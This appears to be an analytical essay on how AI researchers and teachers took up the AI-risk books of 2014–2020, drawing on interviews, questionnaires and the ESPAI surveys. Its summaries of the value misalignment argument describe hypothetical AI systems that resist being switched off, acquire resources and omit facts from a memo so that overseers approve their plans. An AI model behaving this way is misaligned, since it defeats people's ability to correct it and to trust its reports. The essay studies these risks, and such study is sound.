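# How AI researchers and university teachers took up the AI risk books of 2014–2020

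## The books, their argument and what counts as uptake

Between 2014 and 2020, five widely read books came out on the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. Their authors were two philosophers, a physicist, a computer scientist and a writer. A research field was growing around the same problem in those years. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people actually want. AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from AI systems, including alignment and topics such as robustness, a system's ability to keep working in conditions its designers did not foresee.

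Testing whether the books created the field requires being clear about what they claim and what counts as researchers and teachers taking them up. Many people in AI could have heard of an argument that few of them believed and even fewer worked on.

### The five books

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and asks how people might build one and why they might fail to control it. In *Letter from Utopia*, he told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he had no real target audience and had written for "an earlier version of myself". But he wanted people to take seriously that success in AI could bring an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent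 loss of humanity's prospects. He also wanted to break the control problem into pieces small enough for academics to work on.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who began as a cosmologist, wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) for general readers. He opens with a scenario in which AI has overtaken human intelligence and spread through society, then surveys the futures that might follow.

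Stuart Russell also addressed the public in *Human Compatible* (2019). Penguin, his British publisher, advertised it as "the one book everyone needs to read". Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the leading AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. He wants his colleagues to stop building machines around a fixed objective and instead build ones that remain uncertain about what people want.

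Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. He writes about existential risk during a dangerous period that he dates from the first atomic bomb test, and he treats AI as one hazard among several. He too wrote for a general audience.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is a work of reporting, also written for general readers. The computer science department at Brown University, where Christian studied the subject, reported on the book in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020), which says it grew out of four years of research. Christian starts with existing harms, such as those from gender-biased résumé filters and algorithms that help decide bail. When the book came out, the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, posted a long summary, which shows that much of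 the book is a history of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards.

Only Russell was a leading AI researcher when he wrote his book, which matters because an outsider's warning is easy to dismiss. By Russell's own account, the people who worried about superhuman AI in 2010 were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". A researcher who read Bostrom's warning could answer that philosophers do not know what AI programs can do. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, similarly complained that the prestigious people who issued public warnings from 2014 to 2018 were undeniably expert in other fields but had questionable knowledge of AI.

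That answer does not work against Russell, whose textbook the objector may well have studied. The Slate Star Codex blogger, in his *Book Review* (2020), valued *Human Compatible* partly because its existence showed that top scientists now thought AI safety worth a book. *Superintelligence* had filled that role before, but it was older and a philosopher had written it. He also found Russell's book "bizarrely normal" and Bostrom's openly strange. He was already sympathetic to the cause and was guessing how others would react, so his review is weak evidence of what AI researchers did.

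An author's standing in the field may also get him a hearing without persuading his colleagues. Russell gives a whole chapter to well-known AI researchers who disagree with him. He cites, for example, the claim in a report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, that superhuman robots are probably not even possible. Russell suspects tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against what looks like an attack. Bostrom had worried about this too. He told Fitch that developers who felt cast as villains might unite in denying that any risk existed, but he thought this had not happened. Russell's explanation also deserves some suspicion, since an author whose peers disagree with him has an obvious reason to blame tribalism before his own argument.

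### The value misalignment argument

One argument runs through all five books, at very different lengths. Russell used the heading "value misalignment" for it in his lecture slides. Its premises are these:

1. A capable AI system chooses the actions that it calculates will best achieve the objective it has.
2. People cannot specify completely and correctly everything they want, so the objective will be incomplete or wrong.
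3. The more capable the system, the more harm its pursuit of a wrong objective does.
4. Whatever the objective, a system improves its odds by staying switched on, keeping that objective intact and acquiring resources. A capable system with a wrong objective therefore has reason to resist correction.

The conclusion is that a sufficiently capable machine with an incomplete or wrong objective will harm people by pursuing it, and that people may not be able to stop it. The argument doesn't depend on the machine being conscious or malicious. *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, a short summary from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, quotes him as saying the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

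The claim that harm grows with capability is probably the least obvious. If the objective mentions only some of the features of the world that people care about, the machine gives the rest a weight of zero. Any exchange that slightly improves the objective then counts as an improvement, however much it harms those other features. A strong optimiser finds far more of these exchanges than a weak one, which is why, on Russell's slides, the best policy often pushes the missing features to extreme values.

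Goals such as acquiring resources and staying switched on are called instrumental because they are useful for almost any final goal. The standard example, which Slate Star Codex credits to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a machine ordered to make paperclips. It bulldozes forests to open mines, and it resists attempts to turn it off because it would make fewer paperclips if it were off. Bostrom spends much of *Superintelligence* explaining why adding exceptions to the order, such as "kill nobody" or "allow the shutdown", fails to solve the problem.

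Russell prefers more familiar examples. An algorithm that picks posts on a social network typically has the objective of maximising clicks. It can do this by showing people what they like, but Russell argues that it can also change people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. He says people with extreme politics are more predictable, so making users more extreme can increase clicks, and he links this to the resurgence of fascism. The mechanism is a fair example of a wrong objective, but the historical claim is shakier. Slate Star Codex pointed to studies in which YouTube's recommendations showed no natural tendency to radicalise viewers, so a researcher could accept Russell's reasoning about objectives and still doubt this example.

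The books' claims also differ in strength. Slate Star Codex observed that Russell argues for a much weaker proposition than Bostrom, with no very sudden leap in machine intelligence and no swarms of nanobots. Someone who finds *Superintelligence* far-fetched can still consistently agree with *Human Compatible*, so it is a poor question to ask whether someone agrees with the AI risk books as a group.

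Agreeing with the argument does not commit a researcher to Russell's remedy either. His remedy is the assistance game, a model in which a machine serves a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. If the person reaches for the off switch, the machine treats this as evidence that its plan is going wrong, so it has a reason to let the person turn it off. The difficulty is choosing which preferences the machine should consider possible at the outset. Suppose a person values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A machine that doesn't allow for values that vary by day will never discover this, but one that allows for every conceivable pattern will never generalise from what it sees. Russell concedes that there is "no working example" of a system that solves this.

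### Five grades of uptake

Uptake is the entry of a book's ideas into a field. It has five grades: acquaintance, agreement, citation, teaching and change of research.

*Acquaintance* means knowing the argument, whether or not one has read the book. In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, with responses from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Russell and others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long pressed the case for AI risk, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some participants had misunderstood the case and probably had not yet had time to read *Superintelligence*. MIRI was guessing, and it was a party to the dispute, but many people must have picked up a slightly mistaken version of Bostrom's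 argument from a newspaper or a colleague.

*Agreement* means accepting the argument. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, was acquainted with the worry about superintelligence but did not agree with it, comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

*Citation* means naming the book in published work. A researcher who agrees with every premise may never cite any of the five books, because she writes about image compression and has no reason to mention them. Another may cite *Superintelligence* without reading it, because her opening paragraph needs a reference for "some scholars have raised concerns". Opponents also cite the books. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, a recent philosophy paper, lists Bostrom's book in its references and is about how dramatic threats such as superintelligence compete with less charismatic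 ones, especially climate change, for a finite pool of worry.

*Teaching* means introducing students to the book or its argument. A robotics professor might assign a chapter of *Human Compatible* for one week on ethics without ever mentioning Russell in print, and a colleague who often cites him might leave him out of a crowded syllabus. Assigning a text doesn't imply endorsing it, since some lecturers choose a reading so that the class can criticize it.

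*Change of research* means working on a different problem because of the book's ideas. A researcher may accept the argument, cite Russell and assign him to her students, yet go on improving the same image classifiers as before. She may think that the danger is decades away, see no problem she could usefully attack, or have doctoral students who need publications in an established subfield. Her behaviour is consistent with her beliefs, but a survey of opinions would not show that her research had stayed the same. In *Human Compatible*, Russell quotes a joke in which sceptics and believers both say that a couple of bright people should start on preliminary work and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, differing only in which part they say first. If the joke is fair, knowing which camp a researcher belongs to does little to predict what she will do.

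People do not always pass through the grades in order. A roboticist may study how to specify rewards only because her robots keep finding loopholes in the ones she writes. That is alignment research, but she may never have heard of Bostrom, so her work is not evidence of uptake.

### Two difficulties of attribution

Suppose a researcher moved into alignment in 2017. There are two difficulties with saying that a book brought her there, and both apply to every grade of uptake.

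The argument is older than the books and reached people in other ways before *Superintelligence* went on sale. Alan Turing said in a 1951 radio talk that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Bostrom had worked out most of the themes of *Superintelligence* in earlier papers. By 2013 Russell was convinced that the issue was possibly the most important one facing humanity, and that November he tried out his ideas on an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. In April 2014 he and Tegmark, with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, published an article in the *Huffington Post* tied to the film *Transcendence*. A piece by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and a fourth author followed in *The Independent* on 1 May, according to a University of Nottingham blog.

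After July 2014 the routes are hard to tell apart. That December the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) attributed the media excitement to remarks by Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as well as to Bostrom's book. MIRI believed that the two men's comments owed much to the book, which would make it an indirect cause as well. MIRI may well be right about their later remarks, but the book cannot explain an article that Hawking signed in April 2014.

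People could also learn the argument from short texts. Russell (2014) set out its core in a few numbered points in *Of myths and moonshine*, his contribution to the Edge conversation. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute reposted the statement as a description of its own position. Anyone who read it had the essentials without opening any of the five books, and years later would probably struggle to say where the idea came from. Some researchers have described how a particular book influenced them, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who read Russell, but for most the only evidence of influence is a sequence of dates.

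Publication dates can also mislead, because the later books report on work already under way. Much of *Human Compatible* presents work that Russell's group at Berkeley had done on the control problem since Bostrom's book, and Christian interviewed people who were already trying to solve it. Crediting either book with the research it describes would reverse cause and effect.

The other difficulty is that AI advanced and grew quickly in the same years. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, began to produce large advances in speech recognition, vision and translation around 2011. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017; some experts had not expected such a result until 2097, if ever. Russell's own AI course had 25 students in 1990 and more than 900 by the time he wrote the book. Investment ran to tens of billions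 of dollars a year, and he estimated that the field had received more in the previous five years than in its entire earlier history. A researcher who watched this could start to worry about highly capable machines without having read a philosopher on the subject. The growth also inflates any raw count, since a field with many times more people will produce more citations of nearly everything.

Musk also gave $10 million for safety research, $1.5 million of which went towards a centre under Bostrom. Grants are a rival explanation for why researchers took up alignment, since they can draw in people whom no book would have. But if *Superintelligence* helped persuade Musk to give, then the book indirectly influenced grant recipients who never read it, and subtracting the effect of the money would understate the book's influence.

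## How many AI researchers know the argument

Interviews and surveys can show whether AI researchers know the value misalignment argument. Vael Gates (2023), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, used interviews that Gates held with 97 researchers in February and March 2022 as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reported a questionnaire that 111 people answered. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is far larger than either study, but Field points out that earlier surveys had not measured familiarity with AI safety.

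### Knowing the name and knowing the idea

Gates talked to each researcher for 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, 92 of the 97 were found through a random selection of papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety, so people who already cared about the subject had no special reason to accept. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and thought the low response rate favoured friendly, sociable people with time to spare.

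Of these researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety in some capacity and 41% had heard of AI alignment. The first figure is surely too high as a measure of who knew the argument, because "AI safety" can mean almost anything that stops a machine from hurting someone. David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher in Toronto, complained in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022) that people were deliberately conflating the subject with making "a robot nanny that won't hurt your kid". The second figure may be too low, because Bostrom used the term "control problem". Someone who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 and then went back to working on image recognition could honestly say in 2022 that she had never heard of AI alignment.

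Field asked about more specific terms. The questionnaire went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme. About 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge programme.

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the claim, in the argument's fourth premise, that machines with very different objectives will pursue the same instrumental goals. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Field added four ordinary machine learning terms for comparison. The table gives the share of respondents who had at most heard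 of each term.

| Term | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |

Among respondents, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, compared with 21% for instrumental convergence. Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, because another 16% knew a little about it and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name.

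The 63% is the most important figure here, because instrumental convergence explains why a machine would resist correction. Bostrom also uses the phrase in *Superintelligence*, so few people who don't recognise it can have read that book closely. Still, 41% knew no more than the name of Markov random fields, which doesn't mean they were unfamiliar with machine learning. People can also know the idea without knowing its name. Of Field's respondents, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, more than twice the share who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

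In early 2022, 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment. More than two years later, 67% of Field's respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem, which is a stricter test. The safety fellows in Field's sample don't explain the difference, because the figure for academics was slightly higher than for the whole sample. But the two studies drew on different populations, and Field concedes that people who already follow AI safety may have been keener to fill in a questionnaire about it. Some real increase still seems likely. More obvious causes than the books are ChatGPT and the statement of May 2023, in which many prominent AI scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both came out after Gates began, whereas all five books were already out by then.

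### Hearing the argument in an interview

Gates's interviews included a short version of the argument, so interviewees did not need to know it already. Gates would ask them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Gates would explain that engineers find it hard to turn human values into something a system can optimise, and may continue to. Gates then asked what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

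Gates next asked about instrumental incentives, using the example of an AI executive that notices some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever might make them refuse, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Gates asked whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, and whether that was dangerous.

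For each of the two claims, 55 of the 97 people called it valid at some point in the conversation. This count is generous, since anyone who ever said "valid" was counted as accepting the claim. For the alignment claim, 58 people also called it invalid at some point, and at least 18 said both within the hour. One person who knew what the study was about did most of the coding, and nobody checked it comprehensively. The numbers support only the rough conclusion that about half accepted each claim and many of them were undecided.

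Thirty of the 55 who accepted the alignment claim had never heard of AI alignment. By those counts, about 53% of the people new to the term accepted the claim, compared with roughly 63% of those who knew it. So quite a lot of researchers had not come across the field but would agree with the books' central argument if someone explained it to them. Some may have agreed out of politeness to the person who had just explained the idea.

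The people who disagreed had several common objections to the alignment claim:

- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of building AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too.
- Testing will catch faults before a system goes into use.
- Nobody will write an objective with such consequences.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

According to several of these, people will make mistakes in stating an objective, but the mistakes will not last or do great harm. Seventeen interviewees also thought misuse of AI was the bigger problem, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

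Researchers usually answered the argument about instrumental incentives by saying that people or other AI systems would keep watch, or that nobody would design an objective that produced such incentives. The second reply is what one might expect from someone meeting the idea for the first time, because the argument is that almost any objective produces the incentive without anyone designing it in. A more considered reply would be that designers can find an objective that removes the incentive, as Russell attempts with the assistance game. In a discussion under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), Gates wrote that the conference authors' arguments were generally less carefully thought through than those of the five hand-picked researchers, who had considered alignment unusually deeply.

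### Familiarity and concern

Field thinks some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the literature. Respondents who knew its terms were less dismissive. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.30 with agreement with that statement and at −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated.

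These correlations are weak, although Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong. Even the largest, −0.30, accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the most basic of the four safety terms, had almost no relation to any of these beliefs. The ten safety researchers in the sample of 111 may also account for part of the correlations. They know the terms, and they rated the off-switch statement 1.29 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.93 among academics. Their answers would produce some correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

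Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Gates found that interviewees who had heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to accept the arguments, but the direction of causation is uncertain there too.

Field's questionnaire included a small experiment that avoids this problem. Each respondent read one passage, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. One passage was Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, which *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* also lists among the readings in a separate comparison. The others were a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk. Respondents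 rated Russell's the most convincing, but concern rose only slightly after any of the readings, and Field could not show that the change was more than chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the questionnaire, so each passage had about 20 readers, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about the effect of reading a book, because respondents spent only a few minutes on a summary.

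At least one sceptic was well informed. The blog post *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) records the views of a Brown University professor who works on machine learning. Littman thought machines as smart as humans would probably arrive eventually, but not for a very long time, and he did not think work on long-term AI risk was valuable. Gates later interviewed him.

### Where researchers had met it

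The interviews give a few hints about where researchers had come across the argument, mostly because people sometimes mentioned their sources without being asked.

Duvenaud, who let Gates publish his interview under his own name, estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on AI safety research. He refers to Yudkowsky, to the economist Robin Hanson, and to Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, two alignment researchers whose work he had read. In the published transcript he never mentions Bostrom, Russell or any of the five books. He does say that another book, E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, changed his thinking.

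This evidence is less conclusive than it looks. Gates removed some passages from the transcript, including the most relevant one here, Duvenaud's answer to when he first heard about AI safety. Duvenaud's favourite analogy for the danger is that primates produced something slightly smarter than themselves, and monkeys now have no say in what happens to them. Russell makes the same comparison in *Human Compatible*, calling it the gorilla problem. Duvenaud may have taken it from Russell, taken it from someone who had read Russell, or thought of it himself. He is also far more involved in alignment than most of the people Gates met, so his reading is weak evidence of theirs.

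In the 97 interviews, the coders noted six people who brought up paperclips, which is a minimum because they did not apply this label systematically. The example is so well known that mentioning it doesn't prove someone had read *Superintelligence*, but it does show contact with the argument that Bostrom popularised.

One commenter on Gates's transcripts believed that many AI researchers had read at least part of *Superintelligence*. Gates answered that most of the conference authors had not heard of AI alignment or thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead. Both could be right about the researchers they knew, since a person who discusses AI safety with AI researchers will tend to meet those willing to discuss it.

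Gates also directed people to the books. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, announced a talk by Gates about the interviews and listed *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* and *The Precipice* as readings. Gates sent interviewees further material after the conversations, so an interviewee who cites one of the books today might have found it through Gates.

### Meeting the argument late

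In July 2022 Gates emailed follow-up questions to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take some new action in their work.

Researchers who reported a lasting effect had not necessarily been persuaded, since Gates did not ask in which direction their beliefs had moved. Of those who had accepted the alignment claim in the interview, 45% reported such an effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the unconvinced may have changed their minds, or only found the conversation interesting. Gates had also interviewed and paid the people being asked, and thought that being friendly, knowledgeable and from Stanford had probably helped. There was no comparison group who had talked to Gates for an hour about something else. None of the 12 who reported new actions had told Gates in the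 interview that they were interested in alignment research.

Even heavily discounted, the effect of one conversation in 2022 is striking, because *Superintelligence* had by then been on sale for more than seven years and *Human Compatible* for more than two. If many researchers were hearing the argument properly for the first time, then the books had never reached them, rather than reaching them and failing to persuade them.

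Age probably explains part of this. The median interviewee was about 30 and had started a doctorate around 2016, so they were finishing an undergraduate degree when *Superintelligence* came out. Because the field is growing so fast, many researchers enter it after a book's reviews and newspaper interviews have stopped. Senior researchers were somewhat more likely to have heard of AI alignment, although they had also had more years to hear of it.

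When a researcher first hears the argument from an interviewer or a questionnaire and accepts it minutes later, her agreement is no evidence that a book persuaded her. But even if few researchers knew the argument, the books could still have had a large effect on a few people. Only three of the 97 were already working on alignment, and a book that reached only those three could have mattered a great deal to alignment research while barely changing the averages.

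## What AI researchers say about the argument in surveys

Gates explained the value misalignment argument to 97 researchers one at a time. AI Impacts has put a written version to far more people in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and has kept the wording the same since 2016, so the answers can be compared over time. Two other polls from around the time of *Superintelligence* are closer to the book, but neither included a question about what researchers thought of its argument.

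### Two polls about superintelligence

Bostrom ran one of these surveys himself, with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Starting in 2012, they wrote to about 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI, and 170 replied. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, people in the philosophy of AI and other very speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, while people in normal technical research gave about 7%.

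The answer therefore depended heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. The lower figure is the relevant one for AI researchers. It is a baseline, because these technical researchers had not yet had a chance to read *Superintelligence* when they put the chance of catastrophe at about one in fourteen. According to the post, the least speculative people may have thought the whole issue stupid and not replied.

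Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are chosen for sustained contributions to the field. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Eighty answered. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni's article in *MIT Technology Review* was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

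The poll does not support the headline, because Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell published a reply in the same magazine. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so the majority that Etzioni presented as unworried included one of the most publicly worried people in AI. Etzioni did find some real disagreement with Bostrom, since a quarter of the fellows thought superintelligence would never arrive.

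### The passage by Russell

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In May and June 2016, the team surveyed researchers who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML in 2015. They contacted 1,634 people and 352 replied. Three of the survey's five authors, including Dafoe, were affiliated with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

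AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces a passage by Russell that some of the respondents, chosen at random, read. The passage condenses the value misalignment argument. It opens with his remark about "spooky emergent consciousness" and then gives two difficulties: the machine's objective may not match human values, and any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources.

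The mathematical point behind Russell's lecture slides is that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values, including any that people care about. He compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for instead of what they want.

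AI Impacts then asked three questions, each with five possible answers:

- Has Russell identified an important problem? The answers run from "not a real problem" to one of the most important in AI.
- Is work on it today more or less valuable than work on other AI problems?
- Is it easier or harder than they are?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reported the 2023 round, cites the passage to *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell's short contribution to the Edge conversation of November 2014. The passage does not come from any of the five books. *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, three years after the first ESPAI, so it cannot have influenced the 2016 answers.

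The survey answers are limited evidence about the books, because respondents had the argument in front of them and could answer without having read *Superintelligence* or heard of Bostrom. A "yes" is evidence that a respondent agreed with the argument, but not that they already knew it. Many of Gates's interviewees accepted the argument on first hearing, and some ESPAI respondents probably did too.

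The claim in the passage is also more modest than those in the books. The passage gives no date and doesn't mention extinction, and the worst outcome in it is a "highly undesirable" solution. A roboticist could call the problem very important while thinking only of loopholes in her own robots' rewards. She could even reject part of the argument and give the same answer, because AI Impacts asked whether the argument points at an important problem, not whether it is sound.

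Two features of the question probably raise agreement. Three of the five answers to the first question begin with "yes", so a respondent with no strong opinion who picks the middle one has called the problem moderately important. Respondents also learn that the argument is Russell's, and many of them will have studied his textbook. But AI Impacts used the same passage and answers each time, so neither feature can explain a change between rounds.

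### The answers

The table gives the answers to the question about importance. The 2022 figures come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | – |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | – |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | 24% | – |
| Yes, very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
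| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| *Very important or higher* | *39%* | *58%* | *54%* |

In 2023 the three lower answers made up the other 46%.

In 2016, 70% of respondents thought that Russell had identified a problem of at least moderate importance. Most of those who replied therefore did not dismiss the argument, though very few put it at the top of the field's problems. By 2022, the share who thought the problem at least moderately important had risen to 82%, and the share who said there was no real problem had fallen to 4%.

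The share who put it there rose from 5% to 21% and then fell to 13%. Only a random subset of respondents saw each question, so the 5% in 2016 was at most 18 people and probably fewer. The rise from 39% to 58% in the bottom row is much harder to attribute to chance. Even if only 150 people had answered in each round, the gap would be more than three standard errors. The drop to 54% a year later could be noise.

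### Important, but worth working on?

Researchers were much less enthusiastic about working on the problem. In 2016, only about a third thought it was at least as valuable as working on other problems in AI. By 2022, 60% did, but most of them rated it as equally valuable, not more valuable. The table shows the 2022 answers on how the problem compares with other AI problems in value and difficulty.

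| Compared to other problems in AI | Value of working on it today | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Much less valuable / much easier | 10% | 5% |
| Less valuable / easier | 30% | 9% |
| The same | 33% | 29% |
| More valuable / harder | 19% | 31% |
| Much more valuable / much harder | 8% | 26% |

58% rated the problem very important or higher, but 27% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues again found that 57% considered the problem harder than others in AI, but that respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on.

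Many of the researchers surveyed accepted that the problem mattered but thought other research was more valuable. In 2022, 40% thought work on the problem was less valuable than other research, but only 18% said the problem was unreal or unimportant, so at least 22% held both opinions. The same subtraction for 2016 gives about a third.

The LessWrong post *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* says it seems crazy not to rank alignment among the most important problems in the field. It also includes a reply, quoting the mathematician Richard Hamming, that a problem is important when "you have a reasonable attack" on it, whatever its consequences. By that standard, it is consistent for a researcher to worry a great deal about misaligned machines but continue her usual work because she sees no promising way to start on the problem. The answers on difficulty fit this explanation but don't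 prove it.

Individual researchers may well put off the problem because they think the danger is too far away to work on now, but changes in when they expect advanced AI do not explain the changes in their survey answers. ESPAI respondents forecast when there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, yet the share who thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others nearly doubled between those surveys. In 2023 the forecast moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but the combined share who called the problem very important or higher did not go up.

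Even calling alignment "as valuable as other problems" is a strong statement. If researchers had chosen their topics on that basis, alignment would have been a large subfield, but only three of the 97 researchers Gates interviewed were working on it. Nearly all of the 97 came from the same two conferences as the 2022 sample.

### Which parts of the argument researchers accept

Russell's passage combines a claim about objectives with a claim about self-preservation and resources, and answers to the question don't show which claim a respondent found convincing. Another part of the 2023 survey gives some indication. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits.

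Most respondents (82%) thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, as one would expect of a strong optimiser with an incomplete objective. But taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. That trait is close to the argument's fourth premise, about resources and resisting correction. Someone who accepts the claim about objectives but not the claim about power will expect machines to do many things nobody wanted, but also expect people to be able to switch them off.

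In 2023, 55% of the researchers surveyed also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In 2016, 74 respondents described the misunderstandings they had in mind. They most often complained that people overestimate the state of the art or underestimate how far away general AI is. Eleven mentioned the belief that AI will control or fight us, six that it will be human-like or sentient, and five that it will go outside its programming.

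A researcher can hold these views and agree with Russell. The machine Russell describes is not sentient, and it does harm by doing exactly what it was programmed to do. That may be one reason his version of the argument appeals to people who dislike talk of robot uprisings.

ESPAI also includes a question about the claim in *Superintelligence* that AI systems would quickly become vastly better than people at all tasks once they had reached HLMI. Grace and colleagues cite Bostrom and the mathematician Irving John Good for this idea. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years of HLMI.

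AI Impacts also gave some respondents a short argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2022, 33% thought this argument was likely to be broadly correct and 46% thought it was unlikely to be. In 2016, 29% had thought it likely.

In the survey, agreement with Russell's modest argument grew in the seven years after 2016, but agreement with Bostrom's more dramatic claim of a fast transition hardly changed. If *Superintelligence* had caused the growth, one might expect some of its readers to have accepted that claim too, although they could have been persuaded only by his account of objectives.

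### Changes in the sample

The rounds differ in whom AI Impacts invited and how many replied. The details of the 2024 round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article that the Hungarian business news site Portfolio published after AI Impacts released the results in September 2026.

| Round | Where respondents had published | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by |
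|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | Six venues | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

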